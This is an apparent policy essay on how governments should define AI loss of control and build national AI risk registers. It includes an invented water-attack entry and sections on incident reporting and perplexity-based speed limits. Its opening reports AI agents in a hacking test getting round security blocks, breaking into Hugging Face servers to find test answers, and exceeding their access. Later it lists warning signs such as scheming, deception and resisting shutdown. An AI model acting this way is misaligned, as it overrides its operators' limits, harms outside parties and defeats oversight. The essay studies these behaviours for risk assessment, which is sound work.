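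In early July, the security team blocked a known route and rebuilt the software store, which also wiped the agents' improvised message board. By 8 July the agents had a new board and a new way out. They were taking a difficult hacking test, and some of those that got stuck looked for the answers on other companies' systems. From 10 July they used exposed passwords and previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

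Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions over several days, but the only customer content they reached was a set of solutions to the test. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI began stopping the test runs after a security alert on 19 July, 54 days after an agent first reached the internet. The company later quarantined the parameters of the model mainly responsible.

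### Whether the breach counts

| Definition | Does it count? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Yes | The agents went beyond the scope their operators intended |
| EU Code, read literally | Yes | People could not reliably direct them |
| EU Code, as Apollo reads it | Probably not | The effect on the EU market was too small |
| RAND, 2025 | Arguable | Oversight failed, but the potential for catastrophe is open to dispute |
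| SB 53's loss-of-control clause | No | The agents stole data but injured nobody |
| International report, 2025 and 2026 | No | OpenAI could stop the runs without extreme cost |
| Apollo's degrees | No, a deviation | The damage appears to be far below $1.4 billion |

The strongest evidence that OpenAI lost control comes from early July, when its staff tried to close off the agents' access and the agents found another way round within days. "Reliably direct" hardly describes that. The strongest evidence against a loss of control is that OpenAI could still identify the model and control its access, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. A model that had copied itself to machines its developer could not find would have been a much harder problem.

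Whether the test counts as a loss of control depends on whether control means the power to stop a system or the actual use of that power. OpenAI could have ended the test on any of the 54 days, but for most of them the people who could have done so did not understand what the agents were doing. Under the international definitions, this still counts as control because recovery was possible throughout. RAND's definition concerns whether oversight actually constrained the system, which it failed to do for several weeks.

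The cost of recovery is also hard to assess. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, at what it called significant cost, but most of that money and time went into preventing another breach. An assessor who counted it as the cost of regaining control could rate a contained incident closer to "extremely costly" just because the company acted responsibly.

OpenAI's own description of the breach changed over the summer. In July it announced an "unprecedented cyber incident", Metz reported in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*. It later wrote that it had first understood the breach mainly as a security issue, but had since traced it to models that used misaligned strategies on hard tasks. In August it called the breach a "warning shot" and wrote that more capable models could make "real loss of control" possible. In a register with one owner for cyber attacks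 and another for loss of control, responsibility for the breach might have moved from one to the other halfway through the investigation.

The choice of definition also affects the records that later assessors will use. From 2027, California will publish a report on the critical safety incidents it learns of, but the companies' own reports are closed to public records requests, according to CalMatters (2025). If the state counted loss of control under the injury clause alone, the July breach would not be included, and a reader could take a total of zero to mean that AI developers had kept their systems under control all year. Constantin notes that the EU's reporting rules may not cover a model that a company uses only internally, so European records might also omit the breach.

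### From a common event to an unprecedented one

Under the broad definitions, loss of control is not rare. In the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An assessor can count such cases and will probably conclude that another is almost certain within five years. No case has met the international definitions, so an assessor using them has to rely on forecasts and expert judgement.

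Impact moves in the opposite direction. A hypothetical example of an invented country illustrates this, using the British scores for likelihood over five years and economic cost.

| Kind of event | How often | Chance in five years | Loss each time | Likelihood score | Impact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break the rules and operators stop them | 4 a year | Almost 100% | £5 million | 5 | 1 |
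| Operators regain control at extreme cost | 0.5% a year | 2.5% | £40 billion | 3 | 5 |
| Nobody ever regains control | 0.01% a year | 0.05% | £5 trillion | 1 | 5 |

The three rows describe the same country in the same year. An official using a broad definition of loss of control would probably rate the common event and place the risk in the matrix's corner for frequent, minor harms. An official using a strict definition would place it in the opposite corner, for rare, severe harms. Each could accuse the other of misjudging the risk badly, even though they agree on every number in the table.

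The rarer events have higher expected losses, despite their low likelihood scores. The expected loss is £20 million a year from the common event, £200 million from the costly one and £500 million from the permanent one. The impact scale doesn't help either, because its top score of 5 covers both £40 billion and £5 trillion.

A worse mistake is to take the likelihood from one definition and the impact from another. A minister might read that AI systems have already escaped their operators' control several times and that loss of control could end civilisation. Both statements can be true, but a minister who combines them might conclude that catastrophe is nearly certain. The reverse error is just as easy. Someone who notes that the July breach injured nobody, and that irreversible escapes have never happened, could conclude that loss of control is both minor and unlikely.

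### What officials and experts have said about its size

British officials have taken the risk seriously without estimating its size. According to the House of Lords Library, Sir Ken McCallum, the director general of the domestic intelligence service MI5, raised future risks from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control" in his annual threat speech on 16 October 2025. The Independent reported that he thought it would be "reckless" to ignore AI's potential to cause harm, but was not "forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios".

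McCallum's wording does not specify a minimum level of harm. On a broad reading, the risk he placed in the future occurred nine months later, when OpenAI's agents got round their restrictions for weeks. If he meant a system that nobody could bring back under control, the risk is still in the future. The House of Lords Library briefing describes both the likelihood and the impact of loss of control as uncertain, which is accurate for severe forms but too cautious for mild ones.

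Experts disagree most about extreme loss-of-control scenarios. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some consider human extinction plausible. Others think that AI will never gain the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report traces the dispute to three questions: what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against people's intentions, and how much access people will give them.

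The July breach bears on all three. The report, published in February, concluded that AI agents could not yet work on their own for long enough to cause a severe loss of control, and that they failed reliably on longer tasks. That part of the assessment is now out of date, because five months later a group of agents kept up an intrusion into a real company for days. The agents were trying to get better marks in a test, and they used access that OpenAI had never meant to give them. But the breach is much weaker evidence that an AI system could survive a determined attempt to shut it down.

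The breach supports both sides of the argument about monitoring. OpenAI found that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. But nobody had switched it on for these tests, and staff who saw earlier signs let the work continue. Anyone who expects monitoring to prevent disasters must therefore assume that companies will use it everywhere and act on what it finds. Tests also become weaker evidence as models learn to recognise them.

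### Whether to settle the definition now

A government could reasonably wait to define loss of control. Researchers have not agreed on which abilities would allow a severe loss of control, or at what level. Stix and colleagues add that control may be lost gradually, with no identifiable moment when it happens. A legal definition written in 2025 might have focused on a single powerful model that copies itself and left out a group of agents that pooled their work on an improvised message board.

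A graded definition can be revised without starting again. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes its boundaries as approximate and recommends different legal duties for each degree. Officials could then move the line between deviation and bounded loss of control as they learned more, and a minor failure would not have to trigger the duties meant for a disaster. While governments wait to agree on a threshold, the people who first see an incident have to decide for themselves whether it is an emergency, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June.

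Revising a threshold makes old and new figures hard to compare. If Apollo lowered its threshold for bounded loss of control from $1.4 billion to $140 million, some past deviations would move into that category, and the count of serious incidents would rise without any new incidents. Officials can keep the figures comparable by retaining the facts of each case and reclassifying old cases under the new threshold.

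A larger problem is that many of these definitions depend on an outcome nobody knows at the start. On 8 July, no official could have told whether recovery would be easy, extremely difficult or impossible. Such definitions could also undermine legislation. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would require companies to be able to turn off their AI quickly in response to threats, including a "loss of control scenario". If that phrase meant a situation with no clear path to regaining control, the requirement would contradict itself, because a working off switch would provide such a path.

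An emergency duty therefore needs a trigger that people can observe early, such as an agent using a password nobody gave it, so RAND's request for detection criteria is at least as important as its request for a definition. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* suggests borrowing the method of indications and warning, which intelligence agencies use to watch for signs of a threat. OpenAI now uses its most severe alerts as a trigger. It expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so they do not have to decide first whether they have lost control.

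Outcomes are still the right basis for planning what to do. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) splits the 2026 international definition into two cases, one where regaining control would be extremely costly and one where it would be impossible. In the first case, governments need plans to contain the system, perhaps by shutting down networks or power supplies. In the second, a response plan is useless, so governments have to prevent the situation from arising. A boundary like this is easier to defend than a monetary threshold because officials would act differently on either side of it.

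But Gruetzemacher's scheme also shows that people can use the same wording and mean different things by it. It includes societies that become too dependent on AI to switch it off, a passive form that the 2026 chapter sets aside. Graded definitions are still the better choice, as long as officials publish worked examples with them. The July breach would make a good first example, because an official who knows why it counts as a deviation can judge the next case more consistently than one who has only the definition.

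## What a national AI risk register would need to contain

Worked examples help officials classify events that have happened. To decide how much to spend on preventing the next one, rather than on flood defences or vaccines, a government also needs entries that give the likelihood of a defined event and the harm it would do. None of the published lists has such an entry for AI.

### What the existing lists count

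| List | Purpose | What it counts | Scale | Horizon | Who rates | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK National Risk Register | Planning for emergencies | Reasonable worst-case scenarios | Likelihood and impact, each 1 to 5 | Two years for attacks, five for other risks | Departments, with expert review | Yes, with less detail than the classified version |
| UK Chronic Risks Analysis | Long-term policy and exercises | Trends | None | No fixed period | Nobody | Yes |
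| UK AI Risk Register | Tracking all AI risks to the country | AI risks, including loss-of-control scenarios | Likelihood and impact, on undisclosed scales | Undisclosed | Central AI Risk Function | No |
| US sector assessments | Protecting infrastructure | Uses of AI and broad kinds of risk | None for the level of risk | None | Nine agencies | No, only an audit of them |
| EU AI Act | Assigning legal duties | Uses of AI | Four tiers | None | Legislators | Yes |
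| EU Code of Practice | Controlling risks from advanced models | Systemic risks of one model | Tiers that each company defines | No common period | Developers | Summaries, where necessary |
| China's safety framework | Guiding developers and regulators | AI systems, and the sources of harm | Five grades | None | Companies, following official guidance | Yes |
| MIT expert survey | Comparing kinds of AI risk | 24 broad kinds of risk | Five levels of harm, with a percentage for each | Five years | Experts | Yes |

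Nobody can convert a rating in one row into a rating in another, mainly because the ratings apply to different things. A European "high-risk" label applies to a use of AI, a Chinese grade to a system, and a British likelihood score to an event. Only the National Risk Register and the expert survey publish probabilities for a stated period, but the register has no separate AI scenario and the survey covers the whole world.

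A new register can still borrow the British scales, use the survey's 24 kinds of risk as a checklist, and adopt China's way of tracing a harm to its source.

### Twelve fields

Every field in the table below would have prevented a fault in one of the earlier cases.

| Field | What went wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Defined event | American agencies had to assess "attacks using AI", which could mean a phishing email or a poisoned city. |
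| Causal path | An agency that listed only its own sector's uses of AI would have missed an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where the faulty system belonged to another company. |
| Category | The same attack fits two families of risk in China's framework. |
| Horizon | Machine learning researchers gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad "long-run" outcome, with no end date. |
| Likelihood range, with confidence | Sixteen of the 17 American assessments gave no likelihood, and the averages in the expert survey hid wide disagreement. |
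| Impact by dimension | The survey put a million deaths and a $100 billion loss in the same top level. |
| Evidence, with dates | British officials described the growth of computing power in 2025 with a figure from 2023. |
| Owner | The fact sheet on the break-up of DSIT did not mention who would take over the AI Risk Register. |
| Response | No American agency fully matched its responses to its risks. |
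| Warning signs | OpenAI's staff saw an alert in June and let the test continue. |
| Review trigger | The AI entry in the Chronic Risks Analysis could stay unchanged until 2029. |
| Links to other entries | Britain covers AI in three separate documents and has not explained how a rating in one affects the others. |

The category is the least important part of a register entry, because an entry with a clear event and causal path can move to another category without losing anything. The causal path is probably the most valuable part, because it shows where a response could interrupt the harm. British officials already have some of this material. The UK government's September guidance for public bodies describes how its central AI risk team prepares common scenarios and maps their causes.

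Filling in twelve fields for every AI risk would be a lot of work, but it would be better to have fewer entries than a shorter form. The American agencies completed almost everything on their template and added little else, so a government that drops a field should expect officials to leave out that information. Only events that would do substantial harm at a national level need the full form.

### An invented entry for a water company

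The entry below shows what the twelve fields might look like. All the figures and judgements in it are invented.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Defined event | Attackers disable the control systems of at least one large UK water company, leaving 200,000 or more people without safe tap water for at least a week. |
| Causal path | The attackers use an AI model to find a flaw in a supplier's remote-access software. They enter the company's office network, reach the control network and wipe the controllers. |
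| Category | Malicious use: cyber attack |
| Horizon | Two years |
| Likelihood | With AI: 6.6% to 20%, best estimate 12% (score 4). Without AI: 6% to 10%, best estimate 8%. Added by AI: 0.6 to 10 percentage points, best estimate 4. Confidence: moderate without AI, low for AI's effect. |
| Impact | Score 3 overall. Deaths: 10 to 40 (score 2). Cost: £200 million to £600 million, best estimate £400 million (score 3). Essential services: 3. Public behaviour: 2. Security: 2. Environment: 1. International order: 0. |
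| Evidence | Incident and near-miss reports, security tests at water companies, tests of AI models, and intelligence on attackers, each with a date |
| Owner | The department responsible for water owns the event. The central AI risk team owns the estimate of AI's effect. |
| Response | Separate the control network from the office network, practise running the works by hand, keep tankers and bottled water ready, and agree an emergency contact at each large AI developer. |
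| Warning signs | A model completes a simulated attack on a water works from start to finish. Criminals offer a flaw in common control software for sale. |
| Review trigger | Any warning sign, or six months since the last review |
| Links | Existing entry for cyber attacks on water infrastructure; failure of the electricity system; AI as a chronic risk |

To estimate AI's effect, assessors first estimate the chance of the attack if attackers and defenders had only older tools, then estimate how much AI multiplies that chance. Here the chance without AI is 6% to 10%, and the multiplier is 1.1 to 2, with a best estimate of 1.5. AI therefore adds between 0.6 percentage points (6% × 0.1) and 10 points (10% × 1). Subtracting the ends of the likelihood ranges with and without AI would wrongly give a range of minus 3.4 to plus 14 points, because it would combine a pessimistic view of the water company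 with an optimistic one.

The multiplier has to cover AI's help to defenders as well as attackers, so in principle it could be below 1. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the British government has used AI to find and fix 1,352 weaknesses in 548 collections of code across 18 departments. If water companies repaired their software as quickly as criminals learned to attack it, AI might add nothing to the risk.

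The wording of the event also affects the score. The entry covers an attack on at least one company. If the country had 12 such companies, each with the same independent chance of an attack, a national chance of 12% would mean each company's chance was about 1.1%, which would score 3 instead of 4. A company that copied the national score into its own risk register would overstate its risk about elevenfold.

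The £400 million estimate depends just as much on the definition. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official budget forecaster, estimates that a cyber attack on critical national infrastructure could temporarily add over £30 billion to government borrowing, according to SCL's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill introduced to parliament* (2025). A comparable economic loss would score 5. The forecaster must have had a much larger attack in mind than the loss of one water company's controls, so the larger attack needs its own entry.

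### How the entry enters the national assessment

The invented entry has a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 3, which is where officials already place cyber attacks on infrastructure. The matrix would look the same with or without it. The new information is AI's share of the risk, and officials can pass that share to the NSRA in four steps:

1. The AI team gives the water department its multiplier, with the causal path and evidence behind it.
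2. The water department applies the multiplier to its existing scenario and raises the likelihood from 8% to 12%.
3. The NSRA records the whole risk once, under water: 12% of £400 million, or an expected loss of £48 million over two years.
4. The AI register records £16 million as AI's share, with a note that the water entry already includes it.

The correct total for the NSRA is £48 million. Counting the full loss from both registers would raise it to £96 million, and counting the AI team's £16 million as a separate loss would raise it to £64 million.

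In this example, AI makes the attack more likely but no more damaging. If AI also raised the cost of the attack from £300 million to £400 million, its share of the expected loss would be £24 million, which is the £48 million expected loss with AI minus the expected loss without it (8% of £300 million).

The AI team can add up AI's shares across water, electricity, hospitals and other entries to get the total that no British document now provides. But adding the shares of different causes within one entry would count some attacks twice. Suppose replacing old equipment would cut the 12% chance by 9 points, and removing AI would cut it by 4. The cuts add up to 13 points, more than the whole 12%, because either measure would stop the attacks that need both AI and old equipment.

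Some AI risks don't fit any existing entry. For example, the cyber entry covers attacks, so it wouldn't include an AI agent that shuts down a water works by mistake. The AI team would have to propose a new NSRA scenario for that risk, with its own owner, likelihood and impact.

### Incident records

A register could take its likelihoods from records of past incidents if people agreed on what to record. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has proposed a set of terms. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, separate actual harm from potential harm:

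- An **AI incident** is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment.
- A **serious AI incident** involves a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, or a similarly grave harm.
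- An **AI disaster** is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope.
- An **AI hazard** could plausibly lead to an incident. A near miss is a kind of hazard.

The invented water attack would be a serious incident and perhaps a disaster, but the definitions don't clearly classify every case. In October 2026 Narayan described how an OpenAI agent had recently got past the Australian government's defences. Eastern Eye quotes Narayan as saying that no personal medical records were known to have been accessed, which makes the breach sound like a near miss. But Perset and Aranda count financial loss as harm to property, so the cost of investigating the breach might make it an incident.

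The word "hazard" is also too broad for counting, because it covers near misses as well as circumstances and AI-related risks that could lead to an incident. A water company with an insecure AI system has a hazard every day, even if nothing happens. An assessor who wants to know how often disasters almost occur needs near misses listed separately.

The OECD followed its definitions with a standard form for reporting AI incidents. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) started with 88 possible questions from four existing systems, including a database of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls. They chose 29. Ten appear in at least three of the four systems, and the other 19 add details such as the amount of harm.

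Only seven of the 29 questions are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, information about the person reporting it, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The optional questions include the date, the country, the name of the AI system, the size of the loss and whether critical infrastructure was involved. A person could therefore answer every compulsory question correctly and leave a British assessor unable to tell whether the event happened in Britain or in which year. Perset and colleagues allow other reporting systems to make more questions compulsory, and a national register should do so for at least the date, the country, the infrastructure and the loss.

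The OECD's AI incident monitor takes its cases from news reports, though Perset and colleagues plan to let people submit incidents directly. A count based on news reports rises when journalists become more interested in AI, and it misses most failures inside companies.

A count of incidents depends heavily on how its terms are defined. In the UK, the NCSC rated 204 of the 429 incidents in its 2025 review as "nationally significant", according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. Research for the government, cited by SCL, puts the average cost of a "significant" cyber attack at over £190,000 and the yearly total at about £14.7 billion. Dividing the total by the average gives around 77,000 attacks a year, almost 400 times the NCSC's count, because "significant" means different things in each.

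Even a perfect record would be of little help in estimating the likelihood of an event that has never happened. If such attacks occur at a constant rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn). A two-year likelihood of 25%, the top of the range for a British score of 4, corresponds to a rate of about 0.14 a year. Observers would need about 21 years without an attack to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence, and AI has changed greatly in far less time than that.

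### What near misses add

Near misses are more common than disasters, and they show how far each attempt got. Suppose an attacker has to get past a water company's office network, its control network and its manual backup to cut off the water. In this example, water companies report 100 serious attempts a year. One in ten gets into an office network, and one in ten of those reaches the control network. Staff fail to run the waterworks by hand in one drill out of 20.

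| Barrier | Share of attempts that pass it | Expected number a year |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the office network | 10% | 10 |
| Reaching the control network | 10% | 1 |
| Defeating manual operation | 5% | 0.05 |

An expected 0.05 successful attacks a year gives a 9.5% chance of at least one in two years. Assessors can calculate this figure, and estimate how AI might change it, without any disaster on record. If AI raised attackers' success rate at each of the three barriers by a quarter, the expected number of successful attacks would almost double, because 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 is about 1.95. The two-year chance would rise to about 18%.

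The method assumes that an attacker who passes the first two barriers is no better than average at the third. Attackers who get that far are probably more skilled, so the true chance could be higher than the method estimates. Reports would help correct this if they recorded which safeguard stopped each attempt. The OECD form has an optional question about actions taken, which is close but does not clearly cover this.

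British operators will soon have to report more incidents under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. They will have to report any incident above the legal threshold, whatever its cause, including the failure of an autonomous AI system, as Narayan explained in an answer on Parallel Parliament. They will have 24 hours to report serious attacks, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. An attack that a water company stops at the second barrier might not meet the threshold.

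It is still uncertain whether near misses will be included, because the government has left the details for talks with MPs, peers, experts and operators, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found general support for incident reporting in the research, but proposals whose designs and goals differ and sometimes conflict. The goals of punishment and learning are likely to conflict, because a regulator who wants to punish careless companies will get fewer near-miss reports than one who promises to use them only for learning.

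### Model tests and warning signs

Testing an AI model can measure the capability part of the multiplier before anyone carries out an attack. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists for such tests. ITPro reports that AISI found the length of cyber task AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months. Over two years, doubling every eight months makes tasks 8 times as long, while doubling every five months makes them about 28 times as long.

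A 28-fold increase in the length of tasks a model can complete does not imply a 28-fold increase in the likelihood of an attack. A model that can work for longer may still fail against a control network with no internet connection, and the number of people who want to attack a water company may not change. Assessors therefore need to know which barrier to an attack a test resembles. For example, a model that finds flaws in office software mainly raises the success rate at the first barrier.

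Evidence about defence matters just as much. The government's central monitoring service has helped cut the time departments take to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If attackers need 30 days to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack, a 50-day repair leaves them 20 days to use it, while an eight-day repair leaves none. If AI cuts the attackers' time to five days, they have three days to use the flaw even when the repair takes only eight.

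Warning signs can show that a danger is growing between formal assessments. The Institute for Security and Technology has listed seven indicators for loss of control:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that conflict with people's intentions
- manipulating users or operators
- deceiving people
- resisting shutdown, correction or replacement
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing a goal that worked in training but causes harm elsewhere
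- drifting away from safe behaviour over time

The institute distinguishes an indicator, a behaviour that could signal danger, from an indication, documented evidence that the behaviour has happened. It found evidence for all seven indicators in experiments, academic research or real use. It also set out warning levels from 0, where nobody has seen any of the behaviours, to 5, where corrective measures no longer work and the harm is large.

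The levels are easier to apply to trends than to single cases. The Hugging Face breach started in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but it also harmed an outside company, and measurable harm is one sign of level 4. The levels also don't correspond to probabilities. An official who moved a risk from level 2 to level 3 would know that more incidents had occurred in real use, but not how much to raise the risk's estimated likelihood.

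To use a warning sign in a rating, assessors need to know how often it appears when no attack follows. Suppose the water entry starts with a 12% chance of an attack, and a flaw in common control software appears for sale before 60% of attacks but also in 10% of periods when no attack follows. Once the sign appears, the chance rises to 45% (0.12 × 0.6 / (0.12 × 0.6 + 0.88 × 0.1)), which raises the likelihood score to 5. If the sign appeared in half of the periods without an attack, the chance would rise only to about 14%, and officials would soon learn to ignore it.

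### The dispute over perplexity

Capability is only one part of a likelihood estimate, and a disagreement between two leading AI companies in late 2026 shows that it is hard to measure. The other parts seem even harder to measure, since companies can at least test their models' capabilities as often as they like.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Researchers show the model a text that was not in its training data and record the probability it gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that came next. The log-perplexity, or loss, is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. A lower figure means better predictions.

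Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI's figures fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent milestone, when models began regularly solving long-standing open problems in mathematics. Pachocki wanted companies to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross a limit only after reaching a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.

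Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. But loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures Kaplan used, with capability scores from a version of an index that combines many tests.

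| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. A risk register with the same trigger would have prompted assessors to review their estimates for GPT-4.5 rather than for the more capable o3.

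The gap may be large in general. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, at fixed perplexity, open-weight models still improve about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the result also holds for the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, an assessor who tracked only perplexity would miss about half the progress.

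Scores are also hard to compare between companies because different training data and different ways of dividing text into tokens produce different scores, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. For example, two models that predict a page equally well, each with a total loss of 80, would score 0.8 and 1.0 if the first divided the page into 100 tokens and the second into 80. OpenAI also tested on its own company code, which its rivals do not have.

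Companies might also manipulate the perplexity score. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a capable model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite and it appears to be the worst possible model. Anyone would notice that trick, but detecting subtler ones might require skilled auditors. Larsen and colleagues also think a neutral body could fairly easily build a shared test text, and they support a perplexity limit as one part of a larger system.

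Kaplan prefers a combination of measures: tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, data on how much AI speeds up AI research, and outside auditors inside the companies. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, would also give more attention to monitoring and to the share of development work that AI does. For a risk register, Kaplan has the better argument. A sudden fall in perplexity within one company's models is still a good reason to review every AI entry. But perplexity cannot set the multiplier for a water attack, because nobody knows in advance which abilities a model will have at a given score.

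### Keeping an estimate current

If officials revise each entry every two years, the average estimate is a year old. With a doubling time of five months, the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete grows about fivefold in that year.

Britain's dynamic process partly addresses this by letting officials revise any risk at any time. But it depends on someone noticing that an entry is out of date, and owners are busy. A review trigger requires owners to review the entry when a specified event occurs. It also limits the work, because the water department has to reopen its estimate only when a test or incident affects one of the barriers, not every time a company releases a model. Triggers will miss dangers that nobody foresaw, so the invented entry also has a six-month limit.

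### Evidence that companies or agencies keep secret

AI companies hold much of the best evidence. Egan, Michaels and Withers write in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* that technical expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a few companies. They expect voluntary sharing with the US government to become inadequate as companies have more to lose from openness, and want officials to plan for compulsory sharing and testing in case it does. Narayan similarly told Parliament in the October statement that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks.

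Evidence that a developer shows to outside researchers may still not reach a public register. Anthropic let METR study how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the researchers could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to say whether its findings depended on the missing material, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

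That arrangement would also suit classified evidence. A public entry could give the likelihood range and the confidence, then state whether classified evidence had raised the estimate, lowered it or left it unchanged. Readers could not check that evidence, but they would know how much of the rating they had to take on trust. The statement could sometimes help an attacker by revealing that an agency had detected a plan. For those entries, officials could withhold the direction of the change and let the expert panels with security clearance check it.

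### One owner for the event

AI affects risks owned by different departments. Narayan named the NCSC, AISI and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport as partners in writing the government's response plan for incidents involving AI agents. A taskforce under Lord Vallance leads the wider programme, and the security minister is responsible for the cyber plan. A serious attack on a water company would also involve the water department and its regulator.

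Even the UK government's own guidance is out of date. Its toolkit, published on 8 September, encourages departments to keep a log of their AI risks and share it with the central AI risk team at DSIT, a department the prime minister had broken up in July.

Egan and colleagues recommend a single lead agency for AI risks in the United States, with a working group to coordinate the other agencies. A lead agency would help with the multiplier, because one group of specialists can study the models for every sector. But it would be poorly suited to managing the whole event, because those specialists know little about pumps, tankers or chlorine. The invented entry therefore makes the water department responsible for the event and the central team responsible for AI's effect on it. If the two disagree about the multiplier, the entry can show both estimates until they settle it, and the water department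 must still keep the tankers ready.

### How precise a rating has to be

The strongest objection to the invented entry is that its numbers look more certain than they are. An estimate that AI adds between 0.6 and 10 percentage points covers a seventeenfold range, which a critic could say amounts to not knowing.

Whether the range is too wide depends on the decision. Suppose the water department can replace old remote-access equipment for £10 million, which would halve the total chance of an attack over the next two years. If an attack would cost £400 million, the expected saving is between £13 million and £40 million. Even the lowest estimate exceeds the cost of the work, so the replacement is worth doing without first settling the argument about AI.

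Suppose the AI team can spend £4 million on safeguards that would remove half of AI's contribution. The expected saving is between £1.2 million and £20 million, so the safeguards could save less than they cost or up to five times their cost. If better tests of AI models narrowed the multiplier from between 1.1 and 2 to between 1.4 and 1.6, the saving would be between £4.8 million and £12 million, and the safeguards would be worth buying.
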